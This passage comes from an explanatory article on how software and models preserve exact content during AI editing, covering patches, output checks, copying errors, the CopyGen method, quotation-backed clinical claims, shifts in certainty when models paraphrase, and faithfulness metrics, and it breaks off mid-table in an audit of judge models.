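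Pasting the bottle itself into a new scene creates the opposite problem. The model can draw a shadow on the mountain path, since the path is free content, but the steel still reflects a white studio. *Lighting-Consistent Object Transfer Across Radiance Fields* (2026) uses the pasting formula to create flawed training inputs, in which a wrongly lit object is pasted into a scene without the object's shadows and reflections. It then trains a model to turn each input into a correctly lit picture, which means the object's original pixels are not preserved.

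### Patches and locked lines

In code, the model can return a patch, a description of the changes, instead of a new file. A patch that raises the shop's discount looks like this:

```
@@ -1,4 +1,4 @@
-RATE = 0.25
+RATE = 0.30
 
 def sale_price(old_price):
     return round(old_price * (1 - RATE), 2)
```

The first line gives the position and length of the passage before and after the change. A minus sign marks a line to delete, a plus sign marks a line to add, and the other lines are context that helps locate the edit. A separate program applies the patch and leaves any line it doesn't delete as it was. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* describes how GPT-5.1 writes the patch and the user's application changes the files.

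Search-and-replace edits don't need line numbers. The model gives the old text, `RATE = 0.25`, and the new text, `RATE = 0.30`. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* requires the old text to match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation. If the model gets the old text wrong, the edit fails with an error instead of changing something else.

The old text may also occur more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) used a program to express 97 edits with known correct results in several formats. Search-and-replace failed on 11 of them, each time because the search text matched several places. Patches with line numbers worked for all 97 but used about 42% more tokens.

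But a program wrote those patches, and programs can count lines. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small 2024 model, to write each format itself. The scores are the share of tasks it solved on the first attempt, averaged over five benchmarks.

| What the model writes | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The whole program | 57.1% |
| Line-number patch without context | 14.1% |
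| Line-number patch with three lines of context | 33.2% |
| The same, with numbered lines in the input | 37.7% |
| Patch located by matching text, with at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| Whole functions that contain a change | 57.3% |

The patching program in this experiment used only the line numbers, without the usual check that the surrounding text matches, so a wrong number could make it delete the wrong line without reporting an error. A stricter program would have rejected some of the patches with wrong numbers, which is safer but wouldn't have solved the tasks. Larger and newer models may well count lines more accurately.

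Rewriting whole functions closed the gap, but it makes the model regenerate every line of a function to change one. The same group's adaptive version returns the whole program whenever that is shorter than a patch, which keeps the output short but leaves the rest of the file unprotected. Giving a model editing tools doesn't guarantee careful edits either. In a test of repeated edits, described in a later section, basic tools did not reduce document damage.

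A patch can still change anything it mentions, including `sale_price`. To prevent that, the application can lock a file or a range of lines and refuse any patch that would change it. According to its documentation, *apply patch* confines patches to the project's own folder by default. Handschuh and colleagues recommend returning each refusal to the model with a reason, so it can plan again, and limiting the number of attempts.

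If the model adds `DISCOUNT = 0.25` at the top of the file, the locked function moves from lines 3 and 4 to lines 4 and 5. The program must then move the lock too, or find the function by its text. An agent that can run other commands may be able to change the file without the patch tool, so the lock should also be set in the file's permissions.

### Checking the output

Some systems let the model write the protected element and check it afterwards. Such checks are also worth running after placeholders and patches, in case the surrounding software has a bug. Constrained decoding instead limits the tokens a model may choose while it is writing.

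A substring match checks whether the protected string appears in the output. It suits quotations, but short strings can match by accident. A search for "£24" succeeds on "£240.00", and Handschuh and colleagues warn that "not admitted" contains "admitted". For a price, the program should also check that no other digit follows.

Number comparison extracts every number from the input and the output and compares the two lists. It catches a price that the model has changed, dropped or added, but it misses two prices that have swapped places, and it gives a false alarm if "24 hours" becomes "a full day". *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used a one-sided version on translated mathematics problems, measuring the share of the original numbers that reappeared. That share was at least 98.6% in every language, but the measure misses numbers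 that a translation adds. Most checks of this kind also pass an output that is identical to the input. The same paper found 274 texts, 1.2% of those it audited, that had passed its structural checks while still in English.

For whole files, a program can compare hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters, and in practice any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. Beskorovainyi published the hashes of his test documents before running any software on them, so that others could confirm the documents hadn't changed. A hash doesn't show what changed, so it can't distinguish an extra blank line from a new price. To check that one function in a code file stays the same while the rest may change, the program should hash only that function's text.

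When a check fails, the program can repair the output, try again or reject it. Graehl's translation system does all three. It translated 69,480 passages containing numbered placeholders such as `GIVEN_NAME_1`. When the model translated a placeholder's name, the program used the number to restore it. After these repairs, 98.31% of the passages passed. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, retried the other 1,171 and produced passing translations for 86% of them. The system rejected the remaining 164, or 0.24% of all passages.

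Repair is safe only when there is one possible correction. A program can restore a mangled placeholder from its number, but if the placeholder is missing, it has no way to determine where in the new sentence the price belongs. In that case it is better to try again, preferably with a different model or an explanation of the fault, since the same model may well fail in the same way on the same input. Rejecting 164 passages matters little when there are tens of thousands of others, but the shop has only one listing. For the shop, the best fallback is to keep the original sentence and tell the owner that the rewrite failed.

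Graehl's figures count passages that passed the automatic checks, but nobody reviewed whether the passages were right. In a small trial of a related method, where a model supplied new values as it translated, the model put city names in two slots meant for counties, though the format was correct both times.

### What copying cannot do

All these methods need someone or something to decide what to protect. A simple pattern finds prices, but personal names and addresses are much harder to find. On 1,000 synthetic UK documents, the best existing tool in Beskorovainyi's comparison left at least one sensitive value fully visible in 58% of documents. Each document held about 26 such values, so even a low rate of misses affected most documents. His own software left a value fully visible in 0.2% of documents, but he had developed it on documents from the same generator.

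Other elements have no definite boundaries. A placeholder for "up to 24 hours" would prevent rewordings that the owner would accept, but a placeholder for only "24 hours" would let the model drop "up to" and turn a limit into a promise.

A program also can't copy pixels for something that has to look different, such as a bottle in new light. If the bottle also turns a little, the letters of its logo narrow towards one edge, and a strip of steel that wasn't in the photograph comes into view. The photograph has no pixels to paste for this new appearance, so the model has to redraw the bottle.

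## Reproducing text exactly

Software can paste in a quotation only after someone has marked where it begins and ends, and often nobody has. A lawyer may ask a model for the governing-law clause in a long contract, or a shop owner may ask for the most useful sentence in a long review. The model then has to find the passage and, in most systems, write it out again.

If, as assumed earlier, the model copies each token with 99.9% accuracy and its errors are independent, it reproduces a 500-token clause exactly about 61% of the time. To reproduce 99% of such clauses exactly, it could miscopy only about one token in 50,000.

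A few tokens are much harder to reproduce than the rest, so real errors are not independent. Suppose a model is certain to copy 499 tokens of a clause correctly but has a 50% chance of getting the remaining one right. Its accuracy averages 99.9% per token, but it reproduces the whole clause correctly only half the time. Only improving its accuracy on the uncertain token would raise that rate.

### Why models miscopy

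Language models copy text largely through induction heads. These are small parts of the network that match the last few tokens to an earlier occurrence and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. After "Two winters on my", an induction head matches those words to the same words in Maria's review and makes "bike" more likely.

This works well when the last few tokens occur only once in the source, but contracts repeat phrases. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, print part of a loan agreement in which "hereof and thereof" ends a sentence in one clause and is followed by "and supersedes" in another. A head that matched only those three words would find two possible continuations. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) found that when models copy Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text, errors begin mainly at ambiguous tokens of this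 kind and then spread through the text that follows.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, deliberately made the ambiguity much worse by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens until it filled 1,000 tokens. They then flipped some tokens at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all copied less accurately when more of the repeats were left intact. A model could avoid the problem by tracking its position in the source instead of matching content, but the distance between a token and its copy depends on the length of the source, which makes this method harder to learn. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can represent it. However, the small models they trained learned a mixture of the two methods, which fails on long inputs and on repetitive ones.

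The extreme case is a long run of one letter. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copy random text almost flawlessly but often write too many letters or too few when copying such a run. Continuing is easy because the next letter is always the same, but stopping at the right point requires some form of counting. For one class of networks, they prove that past a certain length, rounding inside the computation prevents one more letter from changing the prediction. A network that gets the last letter right therefore keeps writing it instead of stopping.

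New designs can fix much of this. Wen and colleagues give each token a row and a column, like a cell in a table, so that a token and its copy share a column. One-layer models with this design copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times their training length. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a component dedicated to copying, and its 1.7-billion-parameter models reproduced random sequences almost perfectly at lengths where ordinary models got worse. But a company would have to train a new model to use either design, and these models are tiny by current standards.

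Most contracts and reviews are much less repetitive than these test strings, so repetition can't explain every error. Another likely cause is that models also copy meaning. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), some attention heads copy tokens while others, working in parallel, copy the concept behind a word, which is useful for translation. If the concept-copying heads dominate at one token, the output could easily become a paraphrase, though the paper doesn't test that explanation for failed quotations.

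Models also correct mistakes in text they are asked to copy. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested how well models transcribe page images containing scrambled and misspelt words. Instructing two small Qwen models to copy everything exactly and correct nothing removed roughly 30–50% of the errors that this damage caused, but slightly raised their error rate on undamaged text. Asking explicitly for exact copying, which Chen and Ou did not do in their parent-interview test, therefore seems worthwhile, but it is only a partial remedy.

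### Drift and wrong boundaries

Drift is one of two kinds of copying error, which need different remedies. It happens when the model substitutes a plausible but wrong token inside the passage. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was copying a long random key and wrote a lowercase "p" instead of a capital "P", though the characters around it were all correct.

In a boundary error, the model copies every character correctly but starts or stops in the wrong place. When asked to extract a full laboratory procedure from a scientific article, the same model stopped after the first sentence and left out the next one, which described the control cells. The opposite error is an overrun, where the model continues past the requested clause into the next.

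A substring check catches drift, because the altered text no longer occurs in the source. It misses boundary errors, such as copying half a procedure or a clause with its neighbour attached, because the output is still an exact piece of the article. Drift is also easier to repair, since a program can align the output with the source and restore the original characters. Repairing a boundary requires information about what the user asked for.

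### Copy networks and constrained decoding

Before large language models, researchers built copying into the network itself. Guo and colleagues trace this work to Vinyals and colleagues in 2015, Gu and colleagues in 2016 and See and colleagues in 2017. A pointer network outputs a position in the input instead of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A pointer-generator network does both and mixes the results:

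P(word) = g × P_vocabulary(word) + (1 − g) × P_copy(word)

Here g is the weight on ordinary generation, and P_copy is the share of the network's attention that falls on that word in the source. If the brand name "Fell" is missing from the vocabulary, g is 0.3, and 90% of the attention falls on "Fell", then its probability is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Copying lets the network write a word outside its vocabulary but does not guarantee that it will. These networks were meant to improve summaries and answers, where an occasional wrong word did little harm.

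Constrained decoding restricts what a model can output without changing the network. Starting around 2017, translation researchers developed search methods that reject any finished sentence missing a required word. These methods don't ensure that the words appear in the right places, so two required prices could still be swapped. Other constraints forbid tokens that would violate a grammar, such as that of a database language.

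A program can also restrict a quotation to text that occurs in the source, so the model cannot change the wording. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared this method with two others, using Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. One only asked the model for verbatim evidence. The other let the model write a near-copy, then replaced it with the most similar passage in the cited document.

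The score measures how well the quoted evidence overlapped with the correct evidence, from 0 to 100. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B scored 12.8 when only asked to quote, 55.1 under the constraint and 61.9 with matching afterwards. But on biomedical questions, Gemma fell from 28.8 to about 21 with either method. Both methods return real source text, but it can be the wrong text. They can also return nothing, as the system did about 40% of the time on the general-knowledge questions after repeated attempts. In most settings, the models found the right document more reliably than the right passage in it.

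### How CopyGen works

CopyGen (Zhang et al., October 2026) addresses both drift and boundaries. It adds three small networks to a language model without changing the model's own weights. The first determines when to start copying, the second sets how much text to propose, and the third adjusts the check on each proposed token.

At every step, the program finds the longest suffix of the output that appears verbatim in the source. If the output so far is "Here is the review: Two winters on my bike and", that suffix is "Two winters on my bike and". If the suffix is shorter than five tokens, the model generates as usual, so a chance match on "on my" doesn't start a copy. Otherwise, the first small network uses its length and the model's internal state to decide whether to copy.

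The second network then proposes a length, and the program takes that many tokens from the source, starting just after the match. If the match occurs in several places, the program can try several candidates. The proposed lengths are deliberately long. For Qwen3-8B on scientific articles, the median proposal was 197 tokens and the median accepted length was 140.

Next, the language model scores the proposal. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. CopyGen calculates the source margin for each proposed token:

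Δ = source token's logit − highest logit of any other token

If Δ is positive, the model would have chosen the source token anyway. In most correct copies, Δ is well above zero. Drift tends to occur where Δ is slightly below zero, and overruns tend to occur where Δ is slightly above zero at the first token past the end.

The third network therefore adds a correction, b, based on the margin and the model's internal state. It can be positive or negative but never exceeds 8 in size. The program keeps the longest prefix of the proposal in which every token has Δ + b above zero. Suppose the owner wants Maria's sentence without her name. With invented numbers, and whole words in place of tokens, the check might go like this:

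| Proposed word | Δ | b | Δ + b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 7.2 | 0.0 | 7.2 | Kept |
| lid | 6.5 | 0.0 | 6.5 | Kept |
| has | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | Kept |
| never | 5.9 | 0.0 | 5.9 | Kept |
| leaked | 4.8 | 0.0 | 4.8 | Kept |
| Maria | 0.4 | −1.3 | −0.9 | Rejected |

Without the correction, the model would have skipped "has" and begun the paraphrase "the lid never leaks". If it had got past that point, it would have continued into the customer's name.

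If the program rejects even the first token, the model writes one token as usual, with the same correction applied to any token that would continue the source. The process then starts again.

No fixed correction could do this, because the margin for "has" must be raised and the margin for "Maria" lowered, even though the two are almost the same. Zhang and colleagues tried adding 1 to every margin. On the three realistic tasks described below, this raised Qwen3-8B's average from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the learned correction reached 72.9%.

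During training, the correction network learns mostly from tokens with small margins. An in-span token with a margin of −0.3 gets a weight of about 0.57, while one with a margin of 8 gets about 0.0003. When all tokens were weighted equally, Qwen3-8B's average over all four tasks fell from 77.0% to 63.7%.

### What CopyGen achieved

The benchmark has four tasks: extracting clauses from US company filings, returning passages from medical research articles, explaining and then reproducing blocks of Python code, and copying synthetic private keys, which look like random characters. An answer counts only if all of it matches the reference. The scoring ignores blank lines and spaces at either end. For code, it also ignores differences in spacing.

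The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B.

| Task (test items) | Original models | With CopyGen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with CopyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (141) | 13.7 | 23.6 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Articles (145) | 62.3 | 86.4 | 90.6 | 90.8 |
| Code (229) | 76.9 | 82.7 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Random keys (250) | 54.5 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 95.7 |
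| Average | 51.9 | 70.3 | 91.3 | 95.2 |

CopyGen clearly helps models that have had no further training. But its small networks also need training examples, and ordinary fine-tuning does much better on everything except the keys. After fine-tuning, CopyGen adds an average of 3.9 points, 3.6 of which come from the keys. On contracts, it adds one correct answer out of 141 for Qwen3-4B and none for the other two models.

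Training CopyGen also takes roughly half the memory of fine-tuning or less. Output is faster too, because checking a long proposal takes much less time than writing it. Average output rose from 59 to 901 tokens per second, though mostly because of the keys, and on code it rose only from 58 to 91. CopyGen needs access to the model's logits and internal state, so in practice it suits open models that a company runs itself.

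Simpler copying rules mostly failed. One copied the longest matching continuation of the source without using the model. It scored zero on contracts and keys and 12.4% on articles, because a match doesn't show where the requested passage ends. Another allowed only tokens that would continue the source. It also scored zero on contracts, where the answer has to be in JSON, a data format that writes a line break as a backslash and an "n", a sequence that isn't in the contract. On code, however, the two rules scored 92.9% and 89.4%, more than CopyGen, largely because CopyGen hardly helped Qwen3-4B.

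### How much of the contract result is formatting?

Zhang and colleagues also tested three commercial models on the same tasks. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 79 of 141 contracts (56.03%) exactly right. GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, both small models from 2025, scored lower. These results don't establish that large models can't copy a legal clause.

But DeepSeek-V4-Pro also copied 99.2% of the random keys and 97.4% of the code blocks. Since it can reproduce hundreds of meaningless characters without error, an inability to copy English is unlikely to explain why it failed on 44% of contracts.

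The results for Qwen3-4B support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning raised its score on contracts from 8 to 127 of 141 (5.67% to 90.07%). Its score on keys rose only from 134 to 140 of 250, although the training data held 2,250 keys and just 658 contract examples. Since fine-tuning hardly improved the model's raw copying, it probably learned mostly how the answer should look on contracts.

The answer must be a JSON object with the right keys, and each clause must keep its heading, line breaks and indentation. A model that runs two lines together fails, even if the difference might not matter to a lawyer. The paper's sample answer for contracts keeps a page-footer code, "201380721_5", in the middle of a sentence, while its sample for articles drops a citation, "[33]", that is in the source. If the reference answers are like these samples, a model could lose marks for removing a contract's footer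 code and for copying an article's citation.

A further experiment fits this explanation. When CopyGen trained only on articles and code, it did not improve Qwen3-8B's performance on contracts. When it trained on contracts and code, it still raised the score on articles from 77.2% to 85.5%. Skill at copying seems to transfer between tasks better than the conventions of the contract format.

However, fine-tuning can teach copying as well as format, since it raised Qwen3-8B's score on keys from 67.2% to 90.0% and Ministral-8B's from 42.8% to 98.0%. Contract questions may also ask for several clauses at once, and an error in one clause makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each of four clauses right 87% of the time would get all four right about 57% of the time, close to DeepSeek's score. Scoring the clause text alone, ignoring line breaks, would help separate these causes, but Zhang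 and colleagues report only the strict score.

I can't rule out copying errors entirely from these numbers, but a law firm should at least try clearer formatting instructions or a few worked examples before it replaces the decoder. Wording alone can matter a great deal, since one paraphrase of the instruction for articles cut Qwen3-8B's unaided score from 77.2% to 55.9%.

### Exact quotations behind clinical claims

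An exact quotation can still be a poor one. In *Verifiable by Construction* (September 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether models could support medical statements with quotations that a busy clinician could check at a glance.

One study tested fourteen models on questions about four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions about each of 74 subsections, 222 in all. Another model picked the relevant sections once for each question, so all fourteen worked from the same text. Each had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow every claim with a short verbatim quotation.

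A program then checked whether each quotation appeared in the section the model had cited. It accepted exact matches, quotations that differed only in formatting, such as capital letters or the style of a dash, and quotations that marked an omission with an ellipsis. Finally, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether the accepted quotations supported every point in the claim. The table shows eight of the fourteen models.

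| Model | Exact quotations | Accepted quotations | Claims with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.7% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93.0% | 99.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% |

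Ten of the fourteen models quoted exactly at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 94.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% in the parent-interview test. Much of the difference is probably due to the prompts, since only the clinical one required verbatim text, but edited English guidelines are also easier to quote than transcribed Chinese speech. Weaker models can do much worse even on written sources. *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers, found exact matches for 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts and 42% of Mistral Small 4's. Most models' mismatches were fair paraphrases or formatting differences, but Mistral Small invented all or part of more than 14% of its excerpts.

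Supporting claims with quotations was much harder than copying the quotations exactly. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one case, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the reason for taking it, not the week. Additions like this made up 347 of the 401 shortfalls in support among Opus 5's quoted claims. Most of the others overstated the strength of a recommendation, which is a kind of changed qualifier.

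The added details were rarely invented. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence, and it found exact supporting text for 316 of Opus 5's 345 partly supported claims. When those are counted, the guidelines supported 85.1% of Opus 5's claims. Opus 5 had usually drawn on the right material but quoted too little of it. This error resembles stopping too early, and a verbatim check can't detect it.

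Long sentences are part of the reason, since a claim with more details needs more evidence. Opus 5 wrote many more claims of 35 or more words than GPT-5.4 did. But even among claims under 25 words, its quotations fully supported the claim 59.3% of the time, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4.

The prompt's instruction to give a "SHORT" passage was also partly responsible. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage supporting every point of the claim, quotations became about 27% longer. The share of claims fully supported rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 13.2% to 8.3% for GPT-4.1-mini.

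These percentages depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with the original judge on 91% and 89% of them. Whenever they disagreed, the judge had been stricter. A different judge, Grok 4.3, was even stricter and found full support for 53.6% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's quoted claims instead of 73.5%. Opus 5 remained far behind under every judge. Its score also varied between runs, from 37.1% to 43.4%, so small differences between models mean little.

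## Keeping facts and qualifiers when the wording changes

The owner wants new wording for the unquoted text, which is most of the shop's listing, and will accept almost any sentence that makes the same promises as the old one. The rewrite must therefore preserve the meaning. This is harder to check than exact copying, because a program can't simply search for a string.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, suggests looking for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out. If a passage puts a mineral's water content at "roughly 1.5 percent" and the rewrite has "exactly 1.5 percent", a true value of 1.49 percent would fit the source but make the rewrite false. An editor can apply this test without knowing the true value. The test catches only strengthened claims, though, so the editor should also look for situations that the rewrite allows and the source rules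 out.

| What slips | Source | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Now £24.00, was £32.00 | A third off | The discount is a quarter |
| Limit | cold for up to 24 hours | cold for 24 hours | A maximum becomes a promise |
| Negation | the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons | the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits | The other side wins |
| Possibility | the effect may persist | the effect will persist | It can no longer fade |
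| Diagnosis | possible pneumonia | pneumonia | Treatment may start before further tests |
| Quantity | some streams | all streams | One exception refutes the claim |
| Frequency | we often mistake familiarity for understanding | we always mistake familiarity for understanding | No exceptions remain |
| Precision | roughly 1.5 percent | exactly 1.5 percent | 1.49 percent no longer fits |

The first two examples are invented. The negation example comes from a student essay on self-driving cars in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). The student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. When told to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku kept the conclusion but dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison that supported the conclusion, so the argument no longer makes sense.

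### How often certainty shifts

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings as newspaper copy and simplified the radiology sentences for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite, labelled only A and B, and judged which expressed more certainty. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that expressed either more or less certainty than the source.

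| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 lowered it about twice as often as it raised it. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46.1% of the news rewrites, raising it in 15.1% and lowering it in the rest. Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the rewrites, fewer than Haiku, but GPT-5.4 changed slightly more than its nano version.

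The judge counted even slight differences, and people often disagree about those. Agreement among the 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human rating better than a typical individual did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), so its overall rates are more trustworthy than its judgment of any one sentence. Belem and colleagues also ran the judge on human-written news stories about the same findings, and it detected a shift in 23.9% of them. The comparison is loose because journalists may have had other information, but it suggests that the models aren't just reproducing the habits of science reporting.

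In hospital notes, a lost qualifier can change a patient's treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 pairs of a medical concept and a cue, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". Three models summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. When the concept appeared in the output, the models kept its original certainty in only 34–46% of cases and stated it as a definite fact in 38–45%. They added unnecessary hedging in about 2% or less.

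These figures cover lost negations as well as lost hedges, because the cue in 3,233 of the pairs marks a condition as absent. A program extracted the pairs, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct, so some apparent failures are probably errors in the benchmark. Even so, the models' errors were overwhelmingly in one direction. *Epistemic Erosion* (Kaliutau, Nnamdi and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that found shifts of certainty in legal text too.

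Telling the model to keep the qualifiers partly helps. In the hospital test, such an instruction raised the share of preserved certainty levels by 7 to 19 percentage points, but only to 62.5% at best. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts, one of which forbade changes in certainty. The share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and that of news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which removes the bias on average, but an error in a patient's report can still mislead that patient.

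Models can often identify the distinctions they fail to preserve. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the correct level out of five 78.4% of the time. Its errors in summaries therefore seem to come partly from prioritising brevity and fluency.

Models preserve numbers and central facts more reliably. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), eleven open models checked scientific claims against tables and figures, before and after a model had rewritten the claims. Grammar correction and fluency edits hardly affected the models' accuracy. This test is coarse, because a verdict can stay correct while the claim becomes vaguer. When asked for a more cautious tone, a model changed "46.6%" of a study's participants to "approximately 46.6%" and "13%" to "roughly 13%". Four researchers read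 282 rewrites from the conditions most likely to alter meaning and judged 81.8% consistent with the original, though they often disagreed about which ones were not.

### How faithfulness measures work

Developers can't compare thousands of rewrites by hand, so they use automatic measures. Each kind of measure would treat the change from "up to 24 hours" to "24 hours" differently.

An entailment check uses a model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. SummaC, for example, compares the sentences of a summary with those of its source and combines the scores. A good entailment model should catch the change in the listing, since a bottle that keeps drinks cold for up to 24 hours may keep them cold for only 18. But the check only tests whether the output follows from the source, so it passes a rewrite that leaves out a claim or weakens it, for example from "all streams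 are polluted" to "some streams are polluted". Running the check in both directions would catch these changes, but it would also penalise a summary for every detail it properly omits.

Question-answering checks such as QAGS and QuestEval generate questions from the output, answer them from both texts and compare the answers. "How long does the bottle keep drinks cold?" could easily get the answer "24 hours" from both versions. Asking whether 24 hours is a maximum would expose the difference, but the program might not generate that question. The method therefore works better for names, dates and amounts than for qualifiers.

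Some programs instead extract facts from each text as short records, such as (bottle, keeps cold, 24 hours), and compare the two lists. This shows which fact is missing or different, but it misses anything the record has no field for. If the record has fields for a patient and a disease but not for "possible", both versions of the diagnosis produce the same entry. Du and colleagues found the lost hedges because their records included a separate field for certainty. The number comparison described earlier is the simplest check of this type.

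Embedding similarity compares the texts as wholes. A network converts each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and the program calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Texts on the same subject usually get similar vectors, and a word such as "possible" changes them little. BERTScore, a related measure, compares vectors for individual tokens. In the hospital test, BERTScore stayed around 82% in every condition, while the share of preserved certainty levels ranged from 34% to 63%.

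Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from MiniLM, a small embedding model. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, measured cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between personal stories and their rewrites, and took this as confirmation that the style had changed but the content had survived. Abdulhai and colleagues plotted how far essays moved in MiniLM's vector space after editing, and took the movement as evidence that their meaning had changed. An embedding mixes subject, style and claims, so neither conclusion is safe without also reading the texts.

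Finally, a language model can act as judge. Given both texts and an instruction, it could in principle detect any change, but it can also classify a change it detects as unimportant.

### Testing the measures with harmless edits

A good measure should give two summaries the same score if they assert the same things. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested whether six measures do this. They used GPT-4o to change each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, shortening it, replacing words with synonyms, reducing the vocabulary, adding an unrelated sentence from the source, and introducing logically equivalent negations, such as changing "the lid stayed shut" to "the lid did not open". The source documents were science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer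 science papers.

Most of these measures can't process a whole judgment at once, so for each summary sentence the program finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds w neighbouring sentences on each side of them. It scores the summary sentence against each of these snippets and keeps the highest score, then averages those scores over the summary.

All six measures gave different scores to at least some equivalent versions. MiniCheck, a model that classifies whether a text supports a claim, was among the steadiest, but it did poorly on equivalent versions worded with negations, especially in legal summaries. UniEval did poorly on them in all three subjects. AlignScore's scores fell sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased or shortened the legal summaries, or reworded them with negations.

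The scores also depended on snippet length. AlignScore gave the original legal summaries an average of 0.36 when each snippet was a single sentence and 0.64 when it included two neighbouring sentences on each side. A pass mark chosen for one length would therefore be wrong for the other. Averaging can also hide a changed qualifier. If one sentence in a 20-sentence summary changes "may" to "will" and its score drops from 1 to 0, the summary's score falls by only 0.05.

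The test measures false alarms, so it doesn't show how many real changes the measures would miss. GPT-4o wrote the test's edits, and an entailment model checked them instead of people. Models often shift certainty when they paraphrase, so some of these "equivalent" summaries probably changed a qualifier, and in those cases a lower score was correct.

### The same change inside a larger rewrite

In November 2026, Kaliutau tested whether a judge model that rejects a small change still rejects it when the surrounding text also changes.

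The audit used 80 short English passages from a public collection of model-written text, each with one planted change. Forty changes altered a possibility, as in "may" to "will", 29 altered a frequency or quantity, and 11 altered a degree of precision. Four judges assessed every passage in three conditions. In the bare condition, only the planted words differed from the source. In the rewrite condition, Gemma 4 31B had reworded the rest of the passage but copied the altered sentence word for word. The checklist condition used the same rewrites but gave the judges a longer instruction to check every claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and to reject any passage that added or dropped a claim or changed its certainty.

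Each judge saw two controls alongside the altered passage, one that differed from the source only in its heading and one that directly contradicted the source. The judges approved 909 of 924 heading changes and rejected every contradiction, so they understood the basic task.

The judges should have rejected every altered passage. The table shows how many each judge wrongly approved. The last two columns give the differences in percentage points, using only passages with a valid answer in both conditions.

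| Judge | Bare change | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist | Rise from rewriting | Fall with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
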